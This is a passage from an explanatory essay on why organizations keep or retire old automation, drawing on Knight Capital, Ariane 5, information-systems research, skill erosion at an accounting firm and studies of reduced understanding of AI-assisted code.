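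So the tendency probably exists, but its strength depends on the task. We can't tell from the experiments how much it matters in an office. Each participant worked alone for a short time on something nobody else was using, removing a part was free, and the result was visible at once. Retiring the macro takes 60 hours, and its users may not complain until the end of the year. A finance manager who had thought of retiring it could still sensibly decide against it. The experiments are more relevant to cases where retirement would be easy even for the team that had to do it, but nobody suggests it.

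Juvrud and colleagues also used a computer game in which players opened doors by adding or removing blocks. In the final room, players tended to repeat whichever method they had learned earlier. If this carries over to offices, staff who have never seen a colleague retire anything may be less likely to suggest it, though the game didn't test that.

### Knight Capital

So far, keeping the macro has taken a steady 24 hours a year. Obsolete software can also cause a sudden, very large loss, as it did at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

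Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to a different part of the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

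In July 2012 Knight began installing new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders after it should have stopped. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

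Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

*Simplicity* cites the case as a reason to delete code that nobody runs. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the technician's mistake nine years later would still have left one server without the new feature, but the flag would have had no old function to activate. But Power Peg did no damage during those nine years. The loss came when Knight botched its attempt to replace it, so the case is also a warning about careless removal.

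The SEC focused on Knight's controls. It found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss, and that Knight had no automatic limit to stop the router when the firm's total exposure became too large. Power Peg was also disused code inside a system that Knight's technology staff actively maintained, which makes it a little different from a macro that nobody is responsible for.

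### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the accident to a routine that had no purpose after liftoff.

The routine aligned the rocket's navigation unit before launch. On earlier Ariane models, engineers let it run for a while after liftoff so that, if somebody halted the countdown in its last few seconds, they could restart without waiting the 45 minutes or more that a normal alignment took. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the software would match Ariane 4's. The board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well unless they had to.

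Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so one of the routine's results became too large for the 16-bit number used to store it, and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles fully to one side.

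Switching off the routine at liftoff would have prevented this accident, but so would several other measures. The programmers had protected four of the seven calculations at risk of this kind of error but not the other three, one of which failed. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. Nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's flight path. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* nevertheless begins by advising engineers to switch off the unnecessary routine immediately after liftoff and, more generally, to run no software function in flight unless the rocket needs it.

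The routine also had an owner, and the board praised the project's documentation. The engineers kept the routine because it had always worked, a reason that would also occur to the finance team. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that the navigation unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. Those flights were good evidence about Ariane 4, but they couldn't show what would happen on a faster rocket. The macro's years of reliable service are similarly weak evidence about what it will do when the company changes the systems around it.

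### Adding a rare loss to the calculation

Suppose the macro has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a loss equivalent to 10,000 hours of work, perhaps because someone steals its stored password. The expected loss is 50 hours a year, so retiring the macro saves the organization 74 hours a year instead of 24. Retirement then breaks even after 80 / 74 years, or about 13 months instead of 40.

The rare loss makes retirement more urgent for the company but hardly changes the finance team's calculation, because the company as a whole would bear most of it. If the team would lose 100 of the 10,000 hours, its expected saving rises from 6 hours a year to 6.5, and it breaks even after a little over 12 years.

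Experience won't correct the team's view either. If the chance of the loss is 0.5% each year, there is a 95% chance that ten years will pass without it. Most teams that ignored the danger would conclude they had been right, and the few that suffered the loss would learn of the danger only afterward.

Retirement can also go badly wrong, as it did at Knight. If switching off the macro carried a one-time 0.5% chance of the same 10,000-hour loss, the expected time lost to retirement would rise from 80 hours to 130, and the organization would break even in about 21 months. That is still sooner than 40 months, because the team takes the risk of retirement only once but faces the risk of keeping the macro every year.

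### When leaving it alone is right

The result of that calculation depends mostly on the 0.5% figure, and Knight and Ariane 5 don't help to estimate it. We know about them because they ended in disaster. Nobody investigates a disused function that never causes trouble, so there is no count of harmless cases to compare with the famous ones. If the yearly chance were 0.05%, the organization would need 33 months to break even, not much less than if it ignored the rare loss altogether.

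Google's engineers found that improving a system in place was usually cheaper than replacing it, and that a badly managed deprecation could cost more than leaving the system alone. An organization can also handle only so many removals at once. A company with 100 macros like the analyst's would need 6,000 hours to retire them all, not counting any disruption.

Many of these automations wouldn't be worth retiring. If the four teams together lost only 2 hours a year to the macro, the organization would need 40 years to recover the 80 hours it would expect to spend retiring it. Even at 24 hours a year, the macro may not last long enough to justify the work. Google's engineers consider it valid to let a system run until some outside event breaks it. Suppose the company plans to replace its sales system in two years, which will stop the macro for good. Upkeep until then will take 48 hours, and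 the disruption when the macro stops is expected to take another 20. That total of 68 hours is less than the 80 expected for retiring it now.

This comparison leaves out the chance of a rare, large loss. If the macro had a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a 10,000-hour loss, keeping it for those two years would take up an average of 148 hours even before any disruption, and the company should retire it now. A macro that only emails a list is unlikely to do that much damage, but one that logs in to the ledger with a stored password might.

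## What makes organizations replace old systems or keep them?

The finance team's calculation used invented figures, and real managers may not decide that way. Information systems researchers have asked managers what makes them want to give up an old system, and have followed a few organizations as they tried to do so. They call it "discontinuance" when an organization stops using a system.

Research on why organizations replace or keep old systems is fairly thin. Furneaux (2007), in *Time for a Change*, reviewed more than 1,000 articles in seven leading journals and found only four that paid much attention to the end of a system's life, compared with well over 100 about adopting systems. A later review, *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance*, found 55 studies published between 1991 and 2017. It distinguishes five forms of discontinuance, including replacement. The main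 surveys of managers asked about replacement, although an organization can also stop using a system without replacing it.

### Why managers want a new system

Furneaux and Wade (2011), in *An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions*, interviewed decision makers, developed hypotheses from the interviews, and tested them in a random survey of senior information systems managers in the United States and Canada. Managers were more inclined to replace a system if it couldn't do what they needed, if support was hard to get, or if it had few technical links to other systems.

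The macro would now do badly on the first two counts. The new accounting system does its job better, and nobody has supported it since the analyst left. A manager who reviewed it would probably want to end it. But when a vendor stops supporting a commercial product, customers usually get a letter with a date on it. This is a retirement trigger, an event that forces someone to decide whether automation should continue. The macro lost its support when the analyst left, and no letter went out. (An AI agent that kept repairing the macro would be a source of support with no end date.)

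These results fit the idea that automation survives because nobody is in charge of it, since managers who are in charge seem to react to poor performance and poor support. They don't show that it survives because the burden falls on other people. The result about technical links suggests a different reason for keeping old systems. If three workbooks read figures from the macro, removing it is hard even for someone who would get the whole benefit.

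*Legacy system evolution*, an interview study by Tiihonen, Sivula and colleagues, found that organizations began to modernize or replace systems because they were old, used obsolete technology, or were expensive to run or maintain. High costs can prompt a decision only if somebody knows about them, and nobody has added up what the macro costs the four teams.

Managers can also upgrade a system instead of replacing it. According to the survey in *Responding to information system obsolescence*, they prefer to upgrade systems that are valuable, complex and well supported, with few shortcomings and little customization. The analyst's macro would be a poor candidate for an upgrade because she built it entirely for one company and nobody supports it.

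Managers also have more freedom to put off these decisions than they would with a machine. Furneaux points out that software doesn't physically wear out, so an organization can often get more value from a system by keeping it longer. He warns that retiring one too early can waste a substantial investment.

### Does past spending keep a system alive?

People are often reluctant to abandon something they have spent a lot on, even when they can't get the money back. Furneaux and Wade expected this reluctance to discourage replacement, and their interviews supported the idea. But in their survey, past investment did not significantly lower managers' intention to replace a system.

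In their next study, *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, Furneaux and Wade (2017) analysed answers from 112 senior information systems managers. Those who saw greater risks in replacing a system were less inclined to replace it, and the risks were higher for systems that were complex or had received more investment. Prevailing views about which kinds of system an organization ought to have were also associated with higher investment, and so indirectly with higher risk.

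The two findings are compatible if investment affects the decision mainly by making replacement riskier. Suppose, with invented figures, that investment has a correlation of 0.3 with risk, and risk has a correlation of −0.3 with the intention to replace. If investment has no other effect, its correlation with the intention is

0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.09.

A survey would need nearly 1,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small at the usual 5% significance level. With 112 respondents, the chance would be about one in six. The 2011 result therefore doesn't rule out a small effect of past investment, and studying risk separately could show how that effect works.

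This would also make practical sense, because money spent on a system pays for trained staff, custom features and connections to other programs, all of which a replacement might disrupt. With the analyst's macro, the workbooks that three teams have since built around its list are a reason to keep it, and the 20 hours she spent on it are not. The workbooks increase both the chance of a disruption and the time it would take to recover.

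Survey answers can't establish which came first, though. A manager who already wanted to keep a system might exaggerate the risk of replacing it.

The result about risk supports the incentive explanation only if managers are protecting themselves at the organization's expense, as a finance manager would be by keeping the macro for fear of blame. But replacing a complex system can endanger the whole organization, so even a manager who bore all the consequences, good and bad, would be right to hesitate.

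### Four software firms that gave up MS-DOS

After a manager decides to replace a system, the organization still has to carry out the replacement. *Intensifying to Cease* (Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad, 2019) examines how four software firms moved from MS-DOS, Microsoft's older operating system, to Windows. The firms sold office software that ran on MS-DOS, so they had to replace their products as well as the tools and skills they used to make them. Over 18 months in 2008 and 2009, the researchers conducted 49 interviews with managers, technical staff, clients and others in the industry, and examined company documents. The paper uses invented names for the firms.

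| Firm | Employees | Clients | Products depended on each other? | Time to give up MS-DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallCo | 40 | About 10 | No | 3 years |
| MedCo | 100 | About 100 | No | 8 years |
| LargStrict | 900 | About 1,000 | Yes | 11 years |
| LargLenient | 450 | 900 | Yes | More than 13 years |

The employee figures are for 2009. The researchers' narrative gives the dates 1995 to 2005 for LargLenient, which is about ten years rather than 13. Either way, LargLenient took far longer than SmallCo.

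Mehrizi and colleagues started from the theory that using a system reinforces its use. As people become familiar with the system, they stop noticing its details, get better at using it, fit more of their work around it and come to regard it as the proper way to do things. According to the theory, an organization gives up a system by weakening these habits and commitments. But at three of the four firms they studied, staff had to strengthen some of them temporarily before they could retire the old system.

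SmallCo was the exception. In 1993 its chief executive and technical experts concluded that further investment in MS-DOS was pointless. Convincing the financial officer took more than a year, because the old products worked and clients were still asking for them. In 1994 the chief executive and the financial officer split the business. The financial officer took the licence and maintenance contracts to a new company, along with a senior developer and two support staff, and SmallCo sent most requests for help to the new company.

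This is close to what the incentive argument supports, because the person who wanted to keep the old product now received its income and had to maintain it. SmallCo also had only about ten clients and one separate product, so it would probably have had an easier time than the other firms anyway.

MedCo's managers also decided to leave MS-DOS, but the Windows product wasn't ready and clients still wanted the old one. For three years, managers defended the old product and had developers improve it. When clients bought laser printers that MS-DOS had no built-in way to operate, the developers had to learn more about MS-DOS than they had ever known. Some younger staff were so eager to move on that they became a problem for sales. At one demonstration, a senior technician began telling a prospective client about MS-DOS's limitations, and the marketing manager trod on his toes under the table to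 stop him.

At the two largest firms, the products shared data and functions. Clients would not accept new products that couldn't read their old records, so the firms had to build "gateways", programs that carried data from the old system to the new one. LargStrict's production manager compared this to moving all the furniture to a new house while keeping the pieces connected. To build the gateways, staff had to learn more about MS-DOS, the system they were replacing.

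Every change to the old products also made the replacement harder, because developers had to allow for it in the new ones. LargStrict refused many major changes in the two years before launch. It then set clients a strict deadline, which it could enforce because of its strong bargaining position. It also encouraged its MS-DOS specialists to set up more than 15 small companies, which took over the remaining support work.

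LargLenient accepted almost every request. Its production manager said of the clients, "They tell us when we can fully drop DOS." For several years, it had about as many experienced engineers working on connections between the old and new systems as on the new systems. Eventually it set dates for removing the gateways and built them to carry data mainly in one direction, so clients had less opportunity to keep using the old system through the new one.

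The contrast between the two large firms somewhat supports the incentive explanation. LargLenient's clients could ask to keep the old system without bearing all the costs of the delay, although they did pay for support. LargStrict limited those requests and finished sooner. But the firms also differed in other ways, and four cases are too few to show how much the deadline contributed.

Much of the delay came from contracts the firms had to honour and money they were still earning from the old products, rather than from neglect. Each firm had managers who wanted to end the old system and staff they could assign to the job. At MedCo and the large firms, people who had worked on MS-DOS for years did much of the difficult work. LargLenient's head of support said he never sent junior engineers to fix the old systems because "they may go there and never come back".

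The finance team would have to learn how the macro works without the analyst's help. The case also shows that heavy work on an old system can be part of retiring it. If staff began spending more time on the macro, it would matter whether they were moving its users elsewhere or only keeping it going.

### When the new system arrives and the old one stays

Some organizations never finish replacing their old systems. While its global parent company was introducing a standard commercial product, one manufacturing site struggled to replace systems it couldn't operate without. Researchers who studied the site attributed the difficulty to feedback loops between technical changes and people's resistance to changing how they worked, both at the site and in the wider company.

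The site first had to fit a new system around old ones that its work depended on. When an organization replaces such systems only partly, the old and new parts come to depend on each other in ways that are hard to see. These dependencies are technical debt. They make the old system harder to remove, so it stays and more dependencies can build up. Unless managers break this cycle, the debt gradually limits what the organization can change.

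The macro could become harder to retire in the same way. Suppose the new accounting system lacks the codes for one subsidiary, so a clerk sets the system up to read them from the macro's list. This solves the month's problem, but the new system now depends on the old macro. If staff add one such link a year and each takes 10 hours to undo, after three years retiring the macro will take 90 hours of work instead of 60. With the expected 20 hours of disruption included, the break-even time rises from 40 months to 55.

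This cycle could happen because some people benefit while others do the extra work. The clerk saves time today and leaves the link for somebody else to remove. At the manufacturing site, the parent company might have gained from a standard system while local staff did the work of adapting to it. But an owner under pressure to keep a factory running could create the same dependencies for herself, so the cycle doesn't require this split.

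Parts of an old system can also survive inside its replacement. Researchers found that public agencies tended to treat replacement as a technical matter and often carried old features into the new system, because staff wanted to change their procedures as little as possible. An agency could retire the old program and still have employees following a procedure that existed only because of it.

Reporting systems seem especially likely to overlap, since people can keep reading the old reports after new ones appear. *Stuck in the middle* (Rannisto, Penttinen and Rinta-Kahila, 2025) describes an organization that introduced a new business-intelligence system, which turns company data into reports, but failed to discontinue the old one. The paper highlights the organization's lack of control over external systems. If a supplier's program needed the old reports, for example, the organization couldn't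 rewrite that program itself. The supplier might have no reason to do the work, which would fit the incentive explanation, or might be unable to do it.

These cases show how an organization can get stuck, but not how often this happens. Ending a system can also go wrong. *Pulling the plug* (Rinta-Kahila, 2018) describes an IT service provider whose accounting work was disrupted after it gave up its accounting automation.

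### Systems that no manager would think to mention

All this research concerns systems that somebody manages. Furneaux's plan for the survey shows why. He intended to draw names from a directory of the top computer executives at more than 25,000 organizations, and to ask each executive to choose one system the organization was using and answer questions about it. An executive who had never heard of the macro couldn't choose it, and one who had would probably think of the accounting system first.

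The plan also measured discontinuance by asking executives how much longer they expected to use the system. Nobody would have an answer for the macro, because its users might expect the list to arrive next month, but none of them has decided how long the macro should keep running.

The research doesn't measure how long unowned automation lasts, so we have to infer this from systems that have owners, and the inference could be wrong in either direction. If firms with managers, budgets and experts took between three and 13 years to give up MS-DOS, a macro that nobody is trying to retire could last even longer. But the macro is also much smaller than an office software product and has no contracts attached to it, so it might disappear as soon as somebody replaces the computer that runs it.

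To measure this directly, researchers would have to start with the automation instead of the managers. They could list every scheduled task at a sample of companies, identify each one's owner and users, if any, and check each year which tasks were still running. They would also need to compare owned and unowned tasks of similar size and usefulness, because usefulness may make a task more likely both to have an owner and to keep running.

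Some managers know that their records are incomplete. *The legacy time-bomb* (2012), a Computing report sponsored by IBM, surveyed IT leaders in Britain. It concluded that many organizations had hundreds of applications, many of which they could simply retire, and that there was a "troubling lack of insight" into what some of them were. IBM had a commercial interest in the subject, and the IT leaders could only guess how many applications they didn't know about.

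### Who is responsible for retirement?

One small industry survey did ask about responsibility. In 2018, the software company SoftLanding Systems surveyed 46 users of IBM i, an operating system for business computers, at two conferences. Global Security Mag's *IBM i professionals reveal security and compliance concerns with legacy enterprise applications* (2018) reports that 63% said their organizations kept old applications running because the data in them was still useful.

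SoftLanding also asked why organizations didn't move the data elsewhere, and respondents could give more than one reason. *Legacy Apps Kept Alive Just for Data, Survey Suggests* (Woodie, 2018) lists the answers.

| Reason for not moving the data | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of resources | 52% |
| Resistance from business users | 39% |
| Lack of in-house skills | 37% |
| Nobody responsible for retiring applications | 35% |
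| Difficulty of moving the data and keeping it accessible | 33% |

The 35% is about 16 people. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of IBM i users, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 21% to 49%. People who attend conferences about a system are not a random sample of its users. SoftLanding also had a reason to draw attention to the problem, because it sells a product for storing data from retired applications.

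The reasons are also hard to separate. A manager who would gain little from retiring an application may assign nobody to the job, and her staff will then report a lack of resources. This would fit the incentive explanation, but staff might also lack resources because the organization sensibly decided to spend the money on something more urgent. Similarly, users could resist because they still need the application or because they don't have to pay for it.

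A simpler reason to keep an application is that its data is still useful, no matter who pays for it. A company might need ten years of invoices to answer customers or satisfy a regulator. It could switch off the program and keep the invoices, but only if somebody first moved the invoices somewhere staff could read them.

SoftLanding repeated the survey in 2019 with 40 IBM i users at a conference in Britain. According to UNICOM Global's *Legacy applications threaten digital transformation initiatives for IBM i shops* (2019), only 37% could identify a person or team responsible for retiring old systems. The other 63% could not, but only 35% of the previous year's respondents had given the lack of such a person as a reason for keeping old systems. The two groups were small and may have differed, but some organizations may have nobody responsible for retirement and not see that as the reason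 their old systems are still running.

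## How does understanding fade while the automation still works?

An organization can lose its understanding of an automated task even if nobody leaves. People who use a program every day may forget how to do the task themselves, and newer colleagues may never learn. This happened at a Finnish accounting firm, which withdrew a reliable program in 2015 and then found that its accountants struggled to do the task without it.

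*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reported the first interviews at the firm. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added later interviews and a model of how the accountants' skills declined.

### The program that did the accountants' work

The firm has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps accounts for other companies. This includes accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Companies spread the cost of an asset over several years, which is called depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount on its tax return.

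Suppose a company writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts each year but claims only €6,000 for tax, leaving €4,000 to claim later. After five years, the accountant has to keep track of €20,000 in unclaimed costs for that one machine. If nobody records these differences as they arise, it is hard to trace a mismatch to its source. The rules also change often, and official guidance gives accountants little practical help.

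Until 2008, the firm's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a program made for fixed assets. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest. It filled in reports that looked just like the tax office's forms and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed.

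The firm took some care to preserve its staff's knowledge. The program had a function that explained its calculations, and the firm appointed one accountant as "key user" to attend outside training and teach the others.

The program largely eliminated the frequent mistakes in tax reports, along with most of the tax office's questions. When the researchers asked about the danger of relying on it, an accountant with 15 years at the firm said there had been none, because the program worked.

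### What happened when the firm withdrew it

Senior managers withdrew the program in 2015 because they wanted the whole company to use one accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in Excel. The managers hadn't realized how much the old program did or how heavily the accountants relied on it.

Before the change, the accountants asked for extra features in the new system but couldn't say exactly which ones they needed. One recalled that the people planning the change had left out what they called a "luxury feature". It turned out to be the step that allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The old program had always done this automatically, and some of the accountants hadn't known it was necessary.

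After the change, nobody did. Clients and the tax office eventually began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Interviewees put this anywhere from some months to about a year after the change. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's vendor, who worked out the missing amounts in Excel and produced correct tax reports. An accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. By then the key user, who had disliked the decision, had left the company.

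The accountants recovered their skills by studying the tax rules and the old program's manual, looking up past clients' records in a copy of the program that still opened, and copying its forms into Excel to work out how it had reached its results. The firm held workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory, and staff wrote manuals for their colleagues. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, although one who had done fixed assets as a sideline now spent most of her time on them.

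### How good is the evidence?

The researchers found the case by accident. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 people at the firm about automation in general, and three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling without the program. The researchers then interviewed the program's vendor and an expert from a national accounting association, and returned to the firm several times until September 2020. Altogether they conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, totaling almost 25 hours.

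Only four of those people had lost skills themselves, and all of them were describing events from memory. Nobody had tested the accountants before, during or after the years with the program. They also disliked the extra manual work, which may have affected how they described the change. But their accounts agreed with one another, and the missing allocations are harder to attribute to opinion.

Some of the skills missing in this case may never have been learned. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues noted in 2018 that one of the accountants had not done fixed-asset work before the program arrived. Because she had the program, she didn't need to learn how.

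### How reliable automation wears skills away

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with a pattern from management theory called "shifting the burden". A person who is always tired can sleep more or drink coffee. Coffee works sooner, but it doesn't fix the cause of the tiredness, and someone who drinks it instead of sleeping will need more of it.

The accountants had a similar choice. They could make fixed-asset work less of a burden by practising until they were good at it, or by leaving it to the program, which helped immediately. Because the program was almost never wrong, they became complacent and assumed all was well without checking. They then paid less attention to three parts of the job.

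| Part of the job | What accountants did while the program ran |
|---|---|
| Knowing what steps the task involves | Entered the data and rarely opened the explanations |
| Keeping up with tax rules | Paid little attention in training, since the vendor would update the program anyway |
| Checking the results | Sent reports to the tax office without examining them |

As the accountants paid less attention, their skills declined. Doing the task by hand would have been harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the program, and the cycle continued. The head of the unit, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, once asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the program's report.

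In a second cycle, the firm's managers saw no need to insist on training because the program saved time and caused no visible problems. Outside courses were optional for all accountants except the key user, and nobody assessed their skills. This made it easier for them to stop paying attention, while the firm's results continued to look good.

The explanation function may even have encouraged the accountants to rely on the program. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think it reassured them that they could look up the program's reasoning whenever they needed it. They seldom did, and their team leader later said they should have used the function more.

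Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built this model from the same interviews it explains, so the case can't independently test it. They showed the model to practising accountants, who found it useful, but that doesn't establish how common the pattern is. They also cite studies of other business software that found no loss of skill, and others in which workers' knowledge of the software made up for what they forgot about the task.

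### Why this makes retirement harder

If the model is right, each year of smooth running tends to make automation harder to retire. Fewer people remember how to do the task, and those who do may remember rules that have since changed. For the analyst's macro, this would increase both the hours needed to retire it and the cost of any disruption, so a team that put off the decision for five years would find its old estimate too low.

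People probably don't lose the skill at a steady rate, because little is left to lose once nobody remembers how to match the two reports by hand. The accounting study can't show how fast the skill fades, because the researchers arrived after the program was gone.

People have little chance to notice the decline as it happens, because the accountants still saw correct reports and the managers still saw work finished on time. Automation that breaks often is more of a nuisance but keeps somebody in practice. The builder in Murphy's account, whose macro failed most months, must have known the macro well. If an AI agent made those repairs, he would lose that practice too.

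A lack of understanding can also lead people to remove automation too soon, as happened at the accounting firm, where managers didn't know what the program did. A more cautious manager who knew equally little might have kept it for years in case removing it caused problems.

The case also reverses the usual incentive argument. The managers who wanted a uniform system benefited from removing the program, while the accountants got the extra work. An organization that rewards people for retiring old systems could therefore create a new problem if others have to deal with the consequences.

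Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people can safely forget a skill once nobody needs it, so the case doesn't show that staff should practise every automated task by hand. If the firm had bought another program that did the same work, its accountants might have managed the change without relearning much. They would still have been legally responsible for reports they couldn't check, as they had already been for years.

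### Cognitive debt and intent debt

The accountants who once did the task by hand forgot how to do it over several years. With AI, a programmer may have working code that she never understood. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes cognitive debt, a team's loss of shared understanding, from intent debt, missing or lost records of the goals, limits and reasons that should guide changes to the software.

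Storey describes a team of students in a course she taught on starting a business. They had been adding features quickly, but by the eighth week even simple changes were breaking other parts of their product. The students first blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were meant to fit together. They hadn't written down their reasons either.

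The analyst's macro could have both problems. If nobody in the finance department knows that it skips one subsidiary's invoices, that is cognitive debt, and her successor can regain some of the lost understanding by reading the code. The macro also has intent debt if she never recorded why she skipped those invoices, and her successor may not be able to find the reason in the code. Storey argues that people should record their reasons when they make a decision, because reasons can be difficult or impossible to recover later.

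She thinks AI could reduce technical debt while increasing the other two. It can tidy up code and write tests, but it can also produce code faster than a team can understand it. When people write code by hand, even messy code, they have to think about what it should do, and they learn something about it as they write. They may skip that thinking when they accept code from an AI.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding they need for their work, so the size of the debt depends on the task. A finance team that only reads the macro's list may understand the macro well enough for that, but could have a large debt when it decides to retire the macro.

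### How well do people understand code they made with AI?

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, university staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program alone, wrote another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The tasks were small, such as calculating an invoice, and both finished programs had to pass a set of tests.

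The researchers then put four errors into each program a participant had written and five into a program for the third task that the participant had never seen. They asked participants to find the errors without running the code or looking anything up. Participants had not known about this test in advance, so they had no special reason to study their code while writing it.

| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
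|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for participants' experience and skill, the tasks and task order. In this model, people spent about 22% less time per error on code they had written alone than on code they had written with AI. This estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 38%. The advantage of AI-assisted code over unfamiliar code was larger, at about 52%, and more certain. So people who used AI did learn something about the code, though less than if they had written it themselves.

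Using AI was still worthwhile for these small tasks. Participants saved about ten minutes of writing and spent only 30 more seconds searching for errors, although they missed slightly more of them. But they did the search in the same session, and the experiment doesn't show how large the difference would be after three years or in a program with thousands of lines.

Memory probably explains some of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in programs they wrote alone, and 34% in programs they wrote with AI. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have partly measured recall. Someone who returns to a macro years later will have forgotten most of it whether or not they used AI to write it, so this part of the advantage may not last.

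Participants who kept more of the AI's code and copied more of the task description into their requests tended to find errors more slowly. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and lower interest in a task may explain both these habits and the slower error-finding. In interviews, ten participants admitted they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One had stopped checking once the code passed the tests and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

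Participants were more aware of the problem than the accountants had been. Before they learned the purpose of the study, 12 of the 33 who gave usable ratings said they understood their own code better than the AI-assisted code, 18 rated the two equally and three said they understood the AI-assisted code better. Afterwards, all of them agreed that they generally understood AI-generated code less well, though knowing the purpose may have influenced their answers.

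The assistant in this experiment was a fairly small model that could only chat. Coding agents edit the files themselves, which leaves people with less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 students to build a website, some with an agent and others with a chatbot. The agent helped students finish the first task but left them understanding their code less well, and it didn't prepare them to extend the website without an agent. Students still preferred agents for their speed and ease of use, even though they said they understood less.

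Other results are less consistent. Oertel and colleagues summarize an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library did worse on a later quiz. They also cite a 21-person study by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in understanding between people who used AI and people who didn't. These studies measured different things, and most were small. Together they suggest that AI often, but not inevitably, reduces understanding, especially when people leave most of the work to it.

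### What practitioners say about debt they can't see

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 articles and other documents, mostly by people who work in software, published between February 2025 and September 2026. A common complaint was that cognitive debt builds up while the code works, the tests pass and new features ship on time. Teams notice it when they have to change something or deal with a failure. One writer described a ten-minute repair turning into a four-hour investigation because nobody understood the system any more.

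A test can confirm that the macro matches two sample reports correctly even if no one knows why it skips a subsidiary, so passing tests don't show that anyone still understands the code. Writers in the review suggested watching for indirect signs of lost understanding, such as repairs that take longer than they used to or engineers who avoid certain parts of a system.

Another writer compared AI with a senior engineer who leaves. Some of what the engineer knew survives in her notes, messages and memory, but whatever was in an AI coding session is gone when it ends unless somebody saved it. By that reasoning, the knowledge behind a workflow built by AI can be lost on the day it is finished, even if nobody resigns.

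Some people also described a cycle like the one at the accounting firm. They accepted code they hadn't examined, lost the ability to follow their own projects, and so were less able to judge what the AI produced next. Tavantzis and colleagues think this could make developers increasingly dependent on AI, but say nobody has yet studied the cycle properly.

The same writers suggested using AI to recover lost understanding. A developer can ask it to explain unfamiliar code, argue against the developer's own solution or make a video that walks through the program. One proposal was to have an agent quiz developers about new code and refuse to save their changes until they could explain them. The quiz would deliberately make the AI slower to use, so a team under pressure might well switch the quiz off.

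We can't tell from the review how common any of this is. People who write articles about AI may have stronger opinions than their colleagues, and the number of articles peaked in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey made the term "cognitive debt" popular. Many writers were responding to her, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 76 independent observations would be, although the reviewers excluded articles that only repeated her argument.

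### Did anyone ever understand the whole system?

One reply is that programmers have always worked with software they didn't fully understand, such as libraries written by strangers and solutions copied from websites. Storey accepts this. She cites research from the 1980s that found no single developer understood all of a large system, and says a team needs only enough shared understanding to make changes safely. Others go further and argue that developers often don't need even that, just as managers have always had to trust their staff.

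A manager who trusts her staff can ask one of them how something works. In a large system, knowledge of each part may be spread across many people, which is a different problem from nobody knowing about a particular part. At the accounting firm, one key user held much of the knowledge and then left.

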